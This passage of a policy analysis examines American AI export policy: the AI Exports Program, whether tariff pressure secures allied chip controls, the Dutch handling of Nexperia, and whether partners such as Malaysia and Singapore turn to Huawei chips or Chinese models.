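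It is too early to count sales under the American AI Exports Program. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Subsidies for chip factories raise the same problem. A deal to put Microsoft's software in a rich country's ministries would probably need no help, whereas a poorer country choosing between American and Chinese suppliers might need cheap credit.

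The programme also depends on buyers trusting that their access will last. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new model Fable 5 in a dispute over its safety, and Anthropic withdrew the model entirely, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026). A successor was on general release by November, but a foreign hospital or bank that had built a service on Fable 5 would have learned that Washington could shut that service down without warning. BIS filed the rule restricting chip sales to five countries on the same day that Commerce named the 33 packages those countries might buy.

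### Whether pressure works

Those who favour pressure can cite a fairly good record. The Netherlands cancelled SMIC's EUV licence at Washington's request and later tightened its controls on older machines. Malaysia introduced its permits when American restrictions seemed likely. Trump's tariffs have not led any major ally to openly abandon its chip controls. The Netherlands was one of eight European countries he threatened with a 10 percent tariff over Greenland, and it joined Pax Silica five months later.

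Critics reply that these governments often complied for reasons of their own, and that bad treatment will make them harder to persuade next time. The CNAS analysis of the MATCH Act, which is sympathetic to the bill's aims, identifies coordination with allies as the real challenge after a difficult period in American trade policy. The main extensions of Dutch machine controls came between 2023 and January 2025, before the tariffs on allies. That timing fits the critics' view but does not prove it, because Washington was also easing some controls during its truce with Beijing and may have asked allies for less.

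A tariff encourages cooperation only if the partner can escape it by cooperating. Suppose joining an export control would cost a country $5 billion a year in sales to China, and Washington offers in return to lift a tariff that costs the country $8 billion a year. Joining would leave it $3 billion a year better off. But if the country sees an even chance that Washington will reimpose the tariff anyway, the expected relief falls to $4 billion, less than the lost sales, and it should refuse.

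Partners have reason to expect such reversals. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise South Korea's tariff back to 25 percent because its parliament had not yet approved the investment deal. The next month the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind most of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. Countries had promised hundreds of billions of dollars for relief from tariffs that were illegal, although Trump could still tax imported cars and chips under other laws. By November the administration was proposing new tariffs on countries it accused of overproduction. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called its claims about his country "misguided and wrong", according to The Straits Times.

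The Netherlands fared particularly badly over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American restrictions. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of September, a day after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which left European carmakers short of chips. Washington then suspended the rule as part of its own deal with Beijing. The Dutch minister said he had acted because of problems at the company, not American pressure. Even so, Dutch officials asked to take another risk with China would have reason to wonder whether Washington's position would last a month.

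The record suggests that pressure works best on decisions that Washington can easily observe, such as whether ASML ships a machine. It works less well on policing, because Washington cannot easily tell whether a Malaysian customs officer found nothing or never opened the crate. Smuggling through third countries is now one of China's main sources of advanced chips. Tariffs and sudden rule changes have therefore probably hurt existing machine controls less than they have hurt the chances of getting new ones and willing enforcement.

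### Whether partners buy Chinese

There is little evidence that Huawei is selling AI chips abroad, as would be expected if American pressure were driving partners to Chinese hardware. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement within about a day. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a deal. Huawei also announced plans to sell its chips in South Korea in 2026.

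Partners have reasons other than loyalty to choose American suppliers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, which would deter any buyer that also wanted Nvidia's. Huawei also cannot meet demand at home. Its total output for 2026, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, is only slightly more than the 750,000 that Washington has agreed to let Qatar buy. If China solves its memory shortage, Huawei will have more chips to export, and American threats to withhold Nvidia's will be less effective.

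Other forms of hedging are easier to find. Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to a Techkoll headline of 9 December. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a new version of its Southeast Asian language model, after using models from Meta and Google for earlier versions. Qwen's ability in the region's languages explains that choice at least as well as any quarrel with Washington. The choice did not reduce Singapore's access to Nvidia chips, and Qwen runs well on them.
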